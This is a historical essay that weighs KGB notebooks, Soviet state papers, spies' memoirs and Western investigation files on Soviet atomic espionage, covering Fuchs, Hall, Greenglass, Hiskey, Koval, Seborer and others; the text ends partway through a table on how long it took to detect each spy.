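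The order seems to have prompted the London station to pursue Engelbert Broda. The station had sent Moscow a profile of him on 19 December 1941, and from January 1942 he worked in Cambridge as an assistant to Hans von Halban, a leading atomic physicist. His friend EDITH, who worked for the KGB, had thought from the start that he would be easy to recruit. Yet nothing in the notes suggests that the station tried to recruit him until 22 December 1942, less than four weeks after Moscow's order, when it proposed to approach him. By then Broda had given EDITH a detailed report on his own initiative, intending it for the Communist Party. He met a KGB officer at an Underground station on 24 January 1943 and agreed to report regularly. Because the British received American technical bulletins, he could supply information on both countries' work.

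The KGB's San Francisco station was also looking at atomic scientists. In December 1942 it suggested a geneticist at the University of California who knew people in Ernest Lawrence's laboratory and had professional ties to J. Robert Oppenheimer. Moscow was interested, but said in January 1943 that the GRU had been pursuing Oppenheimer since June 1942 and that recruiting him did not seem possible.

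A KGB plan dated 11 August 1943 made atomic work the main priority for the deputy station chiefs in charge of the "XY line" (scientific and technical intelligence) in England and the United States. Kvasnikov was responsible for this work in the United States. The plan is the first document in Vassiliev's notes to rank atomic work above the KGB's other technical targets, but Moscow had been interested in the bomb for at least twenty months by then. The notes therefore suggest that the effort escalated gradually, as Moscow asked questions in April 1942, pressed London that November and changed its officers' priorities in August 1943.

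### How Fuchs passed from the GRU to the KGB

Another document with the same date helps to explain how the KGB obtained its best source. Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, complained to his superior, Vsevolod Merkulov, that the KGB and the GRU were pursuing the same small circle of scientists. He named Oppenheimer and Alan Nunn May as examples. The overlap wasted effort and could expose both services. Fitin argued that the bomb was not purely a military matter and asked Merkulov to concentrate the work in the KGB and transfer the GRU's agents to it.

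The memorandum's contents support a date of 1943, although it sits in the file among papers from August and September 1944. Fitin described the new Soviet atomic laboratory as still getting organized, and he argued for a transfer of agents that had already begun by January 1944. The memorandum would also fit naturally with the plan approved on the same day. Someone probably filed it late or in the wrong place.

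Vassiliev copied no order transferring Fuchs from the GRU. On 29 January 1944 Moscow Center sent New York an account of him, so the two services must have agreed on the transfer between August 1943 and that date. Moscow wrote that the GRU had recruited him in August 1941 on the recommendation of a senior German communist. He worked out of conviction and received no regular pay, though he would not refuse a gift of money. Because he had two years' experience as an agent, New York could start collecting information as soon as it knew what he had access to. The recruitment date agrees with the decrypted GRU telegram from London of 10 August 1941 and is somewhat earlier than the "late 1941" given in many accounts.

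The KGB was unimpressed by how the GRU had handled Fuchs. On 15 February Moscow warned the New York station to be careful because his previous handlers were not known for their discretion. Moscow also forbade its own officers to meet him, which left the work to the courier Harry Gold. By late March Fuchs had handed over another fifty pages, and the station remarked that the GRU had evidently neither guided him nor told him what it thought of his material. In April Fuchs asked for an assessment. The station wanted a list of questions that took account of what he had already given the GRU.

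Fuchs appears in the KGB's records as a new source in early 1944, but he had already been giving the Soviet Union atomic information for more than two years. A historian who had only the KGB's papers might mistake his transfer to the KGB for an increase in spying.

### Complaints from Moscow in 1944

In February 1944 two Moscow Center officers sent Merkulov a report on the KGB's atomic espionage. They dated the effort from the end of 1941, when agents reported that Britain and America were putting major resources into a uranium bomb. (Fitin's report of August 1945 dates "active" work in the United States from 1942. The earlier date seems to cover the whole operation and the later one only its American branch.) The 1944 report listed four people who were helping: Fuchs, Broda, CHAP and the engineer Russell McNutt (FOGEL), who did not know he was helping. The officers wanted to place agents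 in the towns around Knoxville, Tennessee, and Santa Fe, New Mexico. Moscow had thus roughly located Oak Ridge and Los Alamos at least eight months before it heard from Hall.

The Center did not always share or use what it knew. When New York asked about Oppenheimer in December 1944, Moscow answered that it knew only that he worked at Camp-2 and was in charge there. Yet the February report had described his work and politics and named three contacts through whom the KGB could approach him. In the same message Moscow wanted Greenglass to find out what was happening at Los Alamos, "40 miles from Camp-2", although Camp-2 was Los Alamos. Moscow's messages to its stations are good evidence of what it wanted from them, but not of what its files contained.

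Moscow's opinion of New York's work also varied with the reader, as these judgments show:

| Date | Writer and reader | Judgment on atomic work in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 1943 | Fitin to Merkulov | Unsatisfactory |
| 28 August 1944 | Moscow to New York | Unsatisfactory and left to chance |
| 5 November 1944 | Plan that Fitin approved | Going badly, with only one agent recruited |
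| 19 March 1945 | New York to Moscow | Rather slow, with five agents who cannot supply everything |
| August 1945 | Fitin to Merkulov | A network that gives extremely valuable information |
| 28 August 1945 | Moscow to New York | Poor, with no new leads all year |

Moscow complained in August 1944 that the station had missed an opportunity. An unknown person had brought a top secret atomic document to the Soviet consulate in New York, and the station had mentioned it in only a few lines in a list of enclosures. Moscow found the material extremely interesting and demanded that the station identify the visitor.

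The plan of 5 November 1944 was harsher. It stated that most of what the KGB knew about American atomic work came from its station in England, although Moscow had repeatedly sent New York briefings and even a ready-made agent. In that time New York had recruited only McNutt, who had limited access and still did not know whom he was helping. This statement covers recruitment and is not a count of sources. The plan listed Fuchs under England, though he had been in the United States for almost a year.

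The plan was also out of date when Fitin approved it. BEK's report dates his meeting with Hall to Monday, 23 October, and Sax went to the consulate two days later, but New York did not telegraph Moscow about Hall until 11 November. Moscow was complaining about a lack of worthwhile recruits in New York thirteen days after Hall, the most promising volunteer there, had turned up. Historians who relied on the telegram alone would date Hall's approach almost three weeks too late.

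By 19 March 1945 the New York station could list five agents on the atomic project: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, McNutt and BIR. It still admitted to "a degree of slowness" and wanted atomic material at least as good as what it was getting on aircraft and radar. It had been trying for six months to send someone to Hiskey and had paid 200 dollars for a trip, with no result.

Moscow's pressure can explain only part of the growth from one agent to five. The station had taken over Fuchs, Hall had volunteered, and the Army had sent Greenglass to Los Alamos. BIR is the best example of an agent the KGB deliberately placed in the project. It had recruited him in 1935 and told him to take the job at Oak Ridge, but then repeatedly failed to contact him there. In February 1945 Moscow was also ready to supplement McNutt's pay if he moved to Oak Ridge, but he did not want to give up his apartment or a summer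 hotel he had invested $20,000 in.

### After March 1945

The New York operation was most productive in the months after that letter. In the spring Sax took a bus to New Mexico and brought back Hall's notes, copied onto a newspaper in milk, a simple invisible ink. Anatoly Yakovlev, the officer who handled the atomic agents, struggled to make the writing visible again. The station considered the contents very valuable but asked not to receive material that way in future. In June Gold collected papers from Fuchs and Greenglass. On 4 July Kvasnikov sent Moscow a technical description of the bomb and a test date of 10 July, based on largely overlapping reports from Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. The test took place on 16 July.

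Moscow asked New York on 7 August whether it had heard anything about the test, and on 18 August expressed surprise at Kvasnikov's "complete silence" about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. KGB officers in Moscow had learned the details of the first bombing from an American press conference. Kvasnikov explained that a courier was still in New Mexico because Hall had postponed their meeting, and that the next meetings with Fuchs and Greenglass were not until mid-September.

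On 28 August Moscow sent the reprimand in the table, telling the New York station that until recently it had not properly understood how important the leadership considered atomic work. In the same month Fitin was telling his superior, Merkulov, that New York had agents at the most important atomic centers. Fitin had good reason to present his department's work as a success, and Moscow had good reason to make the station feel that it had failed, so neither document is a neutral measure of what New York had achieved. The agents' reports of June and July are better evidence.

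Fitin also wrote that the use of the bomb had moved ENORMOZ to the forefront of intelligence work and that the KGB urgently needed to do more. That autumn one of his officers proposed an expansion, with two-person technical stations in San Francisco, Canada and France and a five-person station in Germany. He also wanted to send fifteen young Soviet scientists to study abroad and later use them for intelligence work.

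He said the KGB had done no atomic work in the western United States since the start of 1944 because it had no suitable officers there. This helps explain why its readable telegrams from San Francisco for that year contain nothing on the subject. He also complained that the Soviet atomic laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of KGB material that it had "barely" used. He too may have exaggerated, since he was asking the laboratory for assessments and better guidance, but his complaint is a reason not to measure the value of espionage by the number of pages stolen.

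Although the KGB was planning to expand its atomic operation, on 8 September Moscow told New York and London to suspend contact with their atomic sources for two or three months, because it had learned that British and American counterintelligence was tightening security. New York asked for an exception so that it could arrange how to find Fuchs if he returned to Britain. Moscow agreed, and Gold met Fuchs on 19 September. Greenglass handed over more material the next day. In October the FBI held the physicist Byron Darling, codenamed HURON, for three days, and the station's agents noticed more surveillance. On 27 October Moscow suspended contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Gold and Julius Rosenberg.

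Moscow had just cut off its best American sources, even though Soviet interest in the bomb had never been higher. Anyone who knew only about the meetings would mistake the sharp drop in contacts in late 1945 for a loss of interest.

The "Enormous" volume that Vassiliev saw ends with that year, but his notes on Greenglass's personal file cover later events. In August 1948 the KGB told Greenglass, who had left the Army and joined Rosenberg's business, to try to get back into Los Alamos. In December Moscow decided that his education was too limited for him to become an independent source there. It then wanted him to study at the University of Chicago, renew two friendships from Los Alamos and look for people the KGB could later recruit. New York had passed him these instructions through Rosenberg by 30 June 1949, two months before the first Soviet atomic test. In August Rosenberg reported that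 the university had no place for Greenglass, that his wife refused to move and that he no longer wanted to go.

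## Soviet government documents and intelligence officers' memoirs

Vassiliev's notes record what Moscow Center asked its stations for, but contain much less about who in the Soviet government wanted the information. Official papers published in Russia since 1992 fill part of this gap. They come mostly from the people who commissioned or used the stolen material, so they are better evidence of what officials wanted than of how many sources there were.

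### Who released the papers

The first batch of documents came from the KGB. In 1992 Anatoly Yatskov, who had handled the atomic agents in New York under the name Yakovlev, gave photocopies to a Moscow institute for the history of science. The institute prepared 14 of them for its journal, as the historian David Holloway recounted for the Cold War International History Project (1994). Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet bomb, then asked the atomic ministry to block publication of two of them because they contained details of bomb design that might help another country. The government withdrew the whole issue, but copies reached researchers.

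KGB reviewers had apparently checked the documents only for clues to sources and methods. The documents therefore show what Soviet scientists received but seldom who supplied it. The KGB also had reason to choose documents that made espionage look valuable, since some of its veterans were claiming that Soviet physicists had contributed nothing to the bomb. The physicists answered that only competent scientists could have checked and used the stolen material. In 1994 the journal's editors pointed out, in introducing Yakov Terletsky's memoir of a Soviet intelligence operation in Copenhagen, that the files on the project's physicists, engineers, guards and prisoners were still secret.

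Those files began to appear in 1998, in a twelve-book collection completed by 2010. Its general editor, Lev Ryabev, worked at the atomic ministry, according to *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001). The nuclear industry has kept control of later releases. In 2019 the state corporation Rosatom published more papers, including questionnaires that six German scientists had filled in (The Moscow Times, 2019).

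### Early reports, 1941 and 1942

Zhang Guangxiang (2023), in a Russian-language article on how espionage helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bombs, used the collection to trace what each service knew. Between July and early October 1941, the GRU learned that Britain had a group studying uranium bombs, that Canada was to produce them and that Germany had begun research. The fragments of the GRU's London telegram of 10 August deal with similar subjects, so the telegram was very likely about the bomb.

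By early October 1941 the KGB had an account of British committee meetings, with estimates of the bomb's power and of how much uranium it would need. This supports dating the KGB's first news to September rather than to the end of 1941, the date given in the KGB's own report of August 1945.

Zhang also writes that Soviet intelligence officers were told in the autumn of 1940 to collect information on British and American nuclear weapons. That would be a year before anything in Vassiliev's notes. But Zhang cites no document for the order, only a report from early 1941 in which an agent called Viktor mentioned uranium-235, so the claim is weak evidence for an earlier start.

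Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, did not act on the reports of 1941. An official named Kravchenko suggested checking them and setting up a commission of physicists. According to Zhang, Beria feared a quarrel with Britain. Andrew Cook, in *Radioactive Leak*, writes that Beria suspected a trick to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end.

In March 1942, after Fuchs warned that the Americans had started work on a bomb, Beria prepared a memorandum to Stalin proposing a scientific advisory body. He did not send it until 6 October, the date under which Russia's Presidential Library lists it. In the meantime, the KGB told its London and New York stations to collect everything they could on military uses of uranium, and Moscow sent New York the seven questions in April. The KGB was already pursuing the bomb while Stalin, in Zhang's account, did not know the details.

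The GRU was also asking questions in 1942, many of them about Germany. It wanted its officers to report on chain reactions and isotope separation and to list the German institutes and scientists involved. Beginning in May, it asked the Soviet Academy of Sciences whether reports of military research abroad could be true. The Academy replied that it had no information about foreign work and did not expect anyone to use atomic energy as a weapon during the war.

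### The uranium order of September 1942

The proposal that Stalin approved came from Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defense Committee, the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired. That spring the GRU had given Kaftanov a captured German officer's notebook containing calculations about an atomic bomb. He and the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted an order, which Stalin received on 27 September and approved the next day.

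The State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) ordered the Academy to resume its research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It required a special laboratory, equipment by 1 January for separating uranium-235, and enough of the material by 1 March for experiments. The decree did not mention intelligence, and none of the five people who received its full text was an intelligence chief. Beria sent his memorandum eight days later, so it cannot have prompted the decree, but the captured notebook may have helped prompt it.

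In 1942 the Soviet government was funding research into whether a bomb was feasible, and even that work went slowly. A February 1943 progress report to Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy on the committee, is in the Wilson Center's archive. By then the laboratory existed, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but the separation equipment due on 1 January was still only a design.

### Kurchatov's assessments

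Stalin and Molotov approved Beria's memorandum, and atomic intelligence was no longer kept inside the secret services. On 27 November 1942 Molotov gave Kurchatov the material to read. Kurchatov wrote his first assessment that day, concluding that the Soviet Union was behind Britain and America in every branch of uranium research.

The next day Moscow Center sent London its order to get more material on uranium immediately. One document comes from the atomic project's papers and the other from Vassiliev's notes on a KGB file. The one-day gap strongly suggests that Kurchatov's reading, or the decision to consult him, led to the order.

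Kurchatov's assessments soon became lists of things to find out. In March 1943 he wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior minister, about plutonium. This element forms when common uranium absorbs neutrons, so a country could use it to build a bomb without separating uranium isotopes. In April the KGB collected more information on plutonium at his request, and by July reports from Britain and America had confirmed that it could serve as an explosive. He also wanted to know about American work on uranium oxides and on uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in diffusion plants. (The collection dates his letter on plutonium to 22 March, but Zhang notes that an assessment of 7 March already refers to it.)

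These requests came before the KGB's plan of 11 August 1943 to give atomic work priority. They make it likely that the KGB was responding to a user of its intelligence who could now tell it what information was missing.

The assessments are of little use for counting sources. The historian Vladislav Zubok explained in *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet "Witnesses"* that Kurchatov and his colleagues knew almost nothing about where the material came from. Kurchatov was also not a neutral judge, because evidence of a large foreign lead helped him ask for resources. On 29 September 1944 he complained in a letter to Beria that Soviet uranium work was still "completely unsatisfactory". Hall volunteered within a month of that letter, so the KGB gained one of its best sources while the Soviet project was still short of support.

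For decades even Kurchatov's colleagues wrote about him without mentioning the intelligence. A biography by Igor Golovin, his deputy in the 1950s, emphasized Kurchatov's scientific intuition. Holloway observed that the published assessments show how much this "intuition" depended on detailed knowledge of American work.

### After Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Beria to run everything from uranium mining to the production of a bomb. Point 13 of the edict required Beria to organize foreign intelligence work to get fuller technical and economic information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and gave him authority over the atomic work of both the KGB and the GRU. The edict made intelligence an explicit part of the government's program, which the 1942 order had not done.

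On 25 January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. He also wanted to make full use of German people, equipment and factories, which the Soviet Union could get without agents in America.

Beria was meanwhile trying other ways to get information. At the end of October 1945, just as the KGB suspended contact with its American sources, he sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with an intelligence colonel and an interpreter to question Niels Bohr. Bohr, a Danish physicist, had taken part in theoretical discussions on the Manhattan Project. Terletsky carried 22 questions that Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared. The mission is further evidence that the drop in agent contacts that autumn was not due to a loss of Soviet interest.

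### Sudoplatov's accusations

The Copenhagen mission became notorious because of Pavel Sudoplatov, whose department had organized it. In his memoir *Special Tasks* (1994), he claimed that Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and the physicist Leo Szilard had all knowingly given atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. If he was right, Soviet intelligence had sources at the top of the American project.

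Sudoplatov's claim about Bohr was the easiest to check. He wrote that the first Soviet reactor had failed to start and that Bohr pointed to the "trouble spot" on a drawing Terletsky showed him. But there was no Soviet reactor when they met in November 1945. The Soviet physicist Yuri Smirnov, writing alongside Zubok, pointed out that work on the reactor's building began only in 1946 and that the reactor started without difficulty on 25 December of that year.

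Beria's original report to Stalin, which Sudoplatov's own department had prepared, surfaced within months of the book and does not mention a faulty reactor. Almost everything in Bohr's answers was already in the Smyth Report, the account of the Manhattan Project that the US government had published that August. When Terletsky asked exactly how many neutrons a splitting atom releases, Bohr would say only that it was more than two. Physicists had published a figure of 2.3 before the war. According to his son Aage, who was present, Bohr had told Danish, British and American intelligence about the approach.

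Terletsky and the interpreter reconstructed the answers in the report from memory, and the interpreter did not understand the physics, so some of the answers are garbled. But if Bohr had rescued a Soviet reactor, Beria would have had strong reason to tell Stalin.

There is no comparable document for checking the claims about Oppenheimer and Fermi, which Manhattan Project veterans angrily rejected. The best evidence against the claims is now in Vassiliev's notebooks, which show that Leonid Kvasnikov was still planning to approach both men in March 1945. He would not have needed to do so if they had already been helping.

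Sudoplatov was 87 and describing events from half a century earlier. He had headed the atomic intelligence department for only about a year, from September 1945. Holloway thought it impossible to separate Sudoplatov's memories from his co-authors' additions. Sudoplatov also wanted to clear his name. In a 1982 petition to the Communist Party, he had already credited the Copenhagen mission with repairing an accident at a nuclear facility.

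Other memoirs have similar problems. Alexander Feklisov, who handled Fuchs in Britain after the war, wrote that the Smyth Report contained disinformation and that Oppenheimer had asked for Fuchs to join the British mission. Zubok found neither claim credible. Beria's son even claimed that Oppenheimer had been at Beria's country house near Moscow in 1939.

### The invention of "Perseus"

In 1991 Vladimir Chikov, a KGB press officer, published a spy story that was harder to disprove because it never gave its main character a real name. *The Atomic Volunteers*, an anonymous online essay, summarizes the story and still defends it. In Chikov's version, Morris Cohen recruited a young physicist from the atomic laboratory in Chicago in the spring of 1942. The physicist moved to Los Alamos early in 1943 and became Moscow's most important atomic spy. Chikov called him "Perseus" and later, in a book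 with the American writer Gary Kern, said his first KGB cover name was MLAD. Yatskov publicly supported the story, and the Russian foreign intelligence service vetted the manuscript.

Venona discredited the Perseus story, because the real MLAD, Theodore Hall, was still a Harvard student in 1942. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Perseus was disinformation meant to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. They point out that Chikov gave Perseus features that did not fit Hall. Kern came to think that Perseus combined Hall with one or more unidentified spies.

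The KGB's internal papers are stronger evidence against an early super-spy. None of the four helpers named in the February 1944 report to Vsevolod Merkulov resembles Perseus, and the November plan listed Russell McNutt as New York's only recruit. The officers who wrote these papers had no obvious reason to hide their best American source from their chief while discussing Fuchs by name.

If Perseus had existed, the KGB would have had a source inside the American project in the spring of 1942, about two years before its earliest documented sources there. The story also led researchers to look for the wrong sort of person. *The Atomic Volunteers* looks for a physicist prominent enough to have attended a small conference of leading theorists in 1947 and to receive obituaries around the world. But Oscar Seborer, whom Klehr and Haynes identified as the fourth Soviet source at Los Alamos, was an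 Army technician who arrived in 1944, and almost every detail of the Perseus legend would have ruled him out.

### The GRU's version

The GRU publicized its role in atomic espionage later than the KGB did and released less evidence to support its account. In *The GRU and the Atomic Bomb* (2002), the Russian writer Vladimir Lota described several GRU sources, including one code-named DELMAR. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin revealed that DELMAR, whose real name was George Koval, had spied for the Soviet Union. Lota used GRU files that are closed to other researchers, and no outsider has had the kind of access to them that Vassiliev had to KGB files. Readers therefore cannot check what Lota left out or whether he dated reports correctly. The GRU also had an interest in claiming some of the credit that the KGB had been receiving since 1991.

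The published collection offers a limited check, since its GRU papers confirm that the service was seeking atomic information in 1942. Individual claims are easier to test where a Western investigation produced its own evidence. Zhang, for example, describes ALEK, who handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-233 in Canada in August 1945, as an intelligence officer, but the Canadian inquiry had long since established that ALEK was the physicist Alan Nunn May. American records can show where Koval worked, but knowledge of what he told Moscow, and when, depends on the GRU's account.

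## Investigations, confessions and trials in the West

Western police and security officers recorded details that Soviet papers usually leave out, such as where a suspect worked and which documents he could have seen. They investigated the GRU's agents as well as the KGB's, so their files are the best available check on the GRU's account. But they rarely noticed a spy unless they were already watching him, he confessed or someone else named him.

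Investigators also had little reason to find out everything a suspect had done. As Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, their priority was to stop the loss of secrets, so they removed people from the project long before they had a criminal case. In 1944 FBI and Army agents saw the Berkeley chemist Martin Kamen having lunch with a KGB officer posing as a Soviet diplomat, and the Manhattan Project promptly fired him. Kamen later testified that they had talked about nuclear medicine, which Haynes thinks may well be true.

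### Alan Nunn May

Igor Gouzenko left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in September 1945 with about 100 secret documents that soon led investigators to the physicist Alan Nunn May. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) follows the case through MI5's files. Within days John Cockcroft, the head of the Montreal atomic laboratory, had listed what May could have known. May knew the complete design of the Canadian heavy-water reactor and had worked with two types of reactor in Chicago. He had no official knowledge of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, though Cockcroft thought he probably had a fair idea of them. Neither the cables nor Vassiliev's notebooks contain such a precise estimate of a source's access.

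MI5 let May return to London, hoping to catch his contacts. But Gouzenko's papers had gone straight to Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, who warned Moscow. May missed the meeting the GRU had arranged for 7 October outside the British Museum. He denied everything on 15 February 1946 but confessed five days later, when his interrogators brought up that meeting. The confession was the only admissible evidence against him. He pleaded guilty on 1 May and received ten years.

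May gave three accounts of when he had started spying. In 1946 he admitted only to passing information and two tiny uranium samples in Canada. In 1949 he told the MI5 interrogator William Skardon that a recruiter had approached him a few hours before he left England. Shortly before his death, he said that he had first sent the Soviets information in 1942, about a possible German radioactive weapon. He also said that in Montreal he had borrowed secret reports from the library for his Soviet contact to copy.

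The last account fits the other evidence best. Gouzenko said May had worked for Soviet intelligence for years, and in August 1943 Pavel Fitin of the KGB named him as a scientist whom both Soviet services were pursuing. Anyone relying only on the 1946 confession would date the start of May's spying more than two years too late.

### Fuchs, Gold and Greenglass

Klaus Fuchs also gave a late date for when he began spying. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he admitted to spying since 1942, but the GRU had recruited him in August 1941. By 1949 investigators using the decrypted cables had narrowed their suspects to Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. MI5 opened Fuchs's mail and tapped his telephone from July but found nothing incriminating. It could not reveal the cables in court either, so the prosecution needed a confession. Fuchs denied spying in December and confessed a month later.

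Fuchs did not tell his interrogators everything. In an extract published by The National Archives as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he was reluctant to say anything that might identify the intermediaries he said he had trusted with his life. He also said that at first he had meant to tell the Russians only that work on a bomb was under way.

Fuchs did not know the real name of his American courier, but he described the man and gave the dates of their meetings. The FBI recognized Harry Gold, whom it had already questioned about industrial espionage. When agents searched Gold's home in May 1950, they found a map of Santa Fe, and he confessed. He also told them about a soldier he had met at an apartment in Albuquerque and gave its address. Ruth Greenglass had rented the apartment, and the soldier was her husband David. He confessed in June and named Julius Rosenberg as his recruiter.

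Rosenberg never confessed, so the chain of arrests did not reach Russell McNutt, his other atomic recruit. It also missed Theodore Hall, who had different couriers. Haynes argues that there would have been no Rosenberg case if the KGB had not told Gold to see Greenglass on a trip planned for Fuchs. The KGB apparently had nobody else to send. The trials of the 1950s therefore made Greenglass famous, while Hall, a better-placed source at the same laboratory, remained unknown to the public.

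Greenglass had a strong reason to please the prosecutors, because he and his wife both risked prison and had young children. However, the decrypted telegrams, which the jury never saw, show independently of his testimony that he was recruited in late 1944.

### Hiskey and Adams

The United States discovered one atomic source during the war. Army security officers began to worry about the chemist Clarence Hiskey in 1944, after a tip that he was a communist. According to The MIT Press Reader, they saw him meet Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living in New York under a false identity. They broke into Adams's hotel room and found notes suggesting that he knew about the Manhattan Project.

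Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him up and sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle. An investigator searched his luggage on the way and found seven pages of notes outlining the project. The Army could have court-martialed him but did not want to draw attention to the bomb.

The FBI took over the surveillance of Adams in late August 1944, after his largest known deliveries. He had sent about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium with a letter that reached Moscow on 13 June. In August the head of the GRU passed another 3,869 pages from Adams to Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister who dealt with Kurchatov. These figures come from Russian papers. American investigators never established how much Hiskey had handed over, and the released files contain no sign that anyone saw him pass Adams anything.

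Adams slipped away from the FBI on 23 January 1946 and reached the Soviet Union. Hiskey's name became public in 1948, when he refused to answer most of a congressional committee's questions. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, partly because the best evidence came from illegal searches.

Hiskey admitted that he had met Adams at a New York record shop in the autumn of 1941, though he insisted that they had bonded over left-wing music. If Hiskey began spying then, he was the earliest known source inside the American program. But he may not have supplied everything that Adams sent. Hotel records show that Adams visited Chicago at least eight times between December 1942 and September 1943, before Hiskey moved there in October 1943, so Adams may have been meeting someone else.

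Vladimir Lota's book on the GRU credits the 1944 material to a scientist code-named KEMP, who supposedly fell gravely ill that September. But a KGB message of 28 October 1948, which Vassiliev copied, attributes the loss of KEMP to his identity having been "completely revealed". Hiskey had just become the first American atomic source named in public, so he was very probably KEMP.

### Engelbert Broda

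MI5 suspected Engelbert Broda, whom the KGB codenamed ERIC, almost from the start of his atomic spying but never caught him. The police had reported in 1938 that he led a group of Austrian communists in London, and the British interned him twice. When he joined the Cavendish Laboratory, the government's scientific research department assured MI5 that he would not work on the more secret part of the atomic project.

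This assurance was worth little because, as Brown points out, the Cavendish scientists discussed all aspects of their work freely. In May 1943 MI5 concluded that there was a "definite risk" of Broda passing whatever he learned to the communists. He had been meeting a KGB officer since January. A month after MI5's warning, an official reported that Broda was now much closer to the secret work because most of his colleagues on less secret problems had gone to Canada. The department refused to send him abroad but left him where he was.

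In 1953 Nunn May married Broda's former wife, which MI5 learned from the newspapers. An officer who reviewed the files that October wrote that MI5 felt sure Broda had spied during the war, "although we have no proof of it", and thought Broda might have recruited May. MI5 had been equally suspicious of Lew Kowarski, a physicist who knew both men, but a later British assessment concluded that he was not even a communist sympathizer. MI5 could not have told from its files alone whether Broda or Kowarski was the spy. Proof that it was Broda came only in 2009, with Vassiliev's notebooks.

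### George Koval

No readable cable is known to mention George Koval, and the KGB's files were unlikely to cover him because he worked for the GRU. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and returned as a trained GRU officer in 1940. The US Army drafted him in 1943. In his papers he falsely claimed that his parents were dead, and he invented jobs to account for his years abroad.

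The Army sent Koval to Oak Ridge in August 1944 as a health physicist, a job in which he checked radiation levels and could go almost anywhere on the site. In June 1945 it transferred him to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that produced polonium for the device that starts the bomb's chain reaction. *Review Sleeper Agent* (Leonardson, 2021) reports that Koval's biographer, Ann Hagedorn, thinks an ordinary personnel decision probably took him to Oak Ridge. If so, his arrival is not evidence of when the GRU decided to target the plant.

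Koval sailed for Europe in October 1948. The FBI began looking for him in 1954 while investigating someone else, and it compiled a file of more than a thousand pages. Leonardson writes that the FBI uncovered his role, but Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* found no conclusions about his activities in the raw files. Although the FBI had held some information about Koval for half a century, Haynes told the magazine that historians had known "next to nothing" about the extent of the GRU's operation against the Manhattan Project until Putin named Koval in 2007.

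### The case against Oscar Seborer

Klehr and Haynes identified Oscar Seborer by combining FBI files released in 2011 with Vassiliev's notes. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. In November 1954 Jack Childs, a communist who secretly informed for the FBI, went to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a former lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg. Childs heard a Canadian party official who had just been in Moscow ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer".
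2. In the autumn of 1955 Needleman told Childs that Oscar Seborer had been "in New Mexico" and later at a submarine base. An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed the conversation. That November he wrote beside Oscar's name that he had given the Soviets the formula for the atomic bomb, then burned the paper. He said that he had been the intermediary between a Russian and two of the Seborer brothers.
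3. Government records supported the outline. Oscar had served at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos as an Army technician and later worked at a Navy sonar laboratory in Connecticut. He left the United States with his brother Stuart in July 1951, and their relatives lost track of them the following year.
4. In Vassiliev's notes, a KGB message of 1947 describes a group of sources organized by INTERMEDIARY, who worked at Amtorg. Three of them were brothers. One brother, GODSEND, had been at Los Alamos and had supplied information on ENORMOZ.
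5. Moscow believed that GODSEND was at a university and wanted to know whether he could return to Los Alamos. Seborer had applied for a civilian job there in May 1947, withdrew a month later and entered the University of Michigan in September.

The match is convincing because the two records are independent. Needleman spoke roughly forty years before Vassiliev saw the KGB message, and Vassiliev's notebooks became public two years before the FBI files did.

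The job application is weaker evidence than Klehr and Haynes suggest. If GODSEND was already a student by the time Moscow asked about his returning to Los Alamos, Seborer had applied for the job and withdrawn before then. The application shows that he considered going back, but not that he was following orders.

It is also unclear how much Seborer gave away. According to the KGB message, the group had "hardly been used for work", which is hard to reconcile with Needleman's claim about the formula. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer had earlier supplied the GRU through Needleman, who knew Arthur Adams, but their evidence is circumstantial. The FBI could have learned more by questioning people who knew the brothers, but a full investigation might have exposed Childs, one of its most valuable informants.

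In *Oscar Seborer* (2020), Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, used the laboratory's archives to work out what Seborer could have known. He writes that Seborer arrived on 21 December 1944 and joined a section that worked on the detonating circuit, the electronics that fired all the bomb's detonators at once. The following spring, Seborer spent five weeks with a group preparing measurements for the first atomic test. After the war he moved to the division that assembled and stockpiled weapons.

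Seborer could therefore have described the detonating circuit, measurement techniques and some assembly procedures. Carr doubts that he had access to the design of the explosive lenses, and thinks he would have known nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium. Carr considers Seborer's access about as valuable as Greenglass's and far less valuable than Fuchs's, and rejects a suggestion by *The New York Times* in January 2020 that Seborer's knowledge probably surpassed that of the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr is judging only Seborer's access, since no known document shows what he passed on. His work at Oak Ridge is also still unknown.

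### How long detection took

The table below covers ten people with access to atomic work whose information reached Soviet intelligence. "First suspected" means suspected of passing secrets, not merely of being a communist. "Identified" means investigators had concluded the person was a spy, whether or not they could prove it. The lag is the difference in calendar years between the start of atomic spying and identification.

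| Source | Atomic spying began | First suspected | Identified by investigators | Lag in years | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | 1941 | By 1964 | 1964 | 23 | By 1993 |
| Klaus Fuchs | August 1941 | 1949 | 1949 | 8 | 1950 |
| Clarence Hiskey | By March 1942 | 1944 | 1944 | 2 | 1948 |
| Alan Nunn May | 1942 | 1945 | 1945 | 3 | 1946 |
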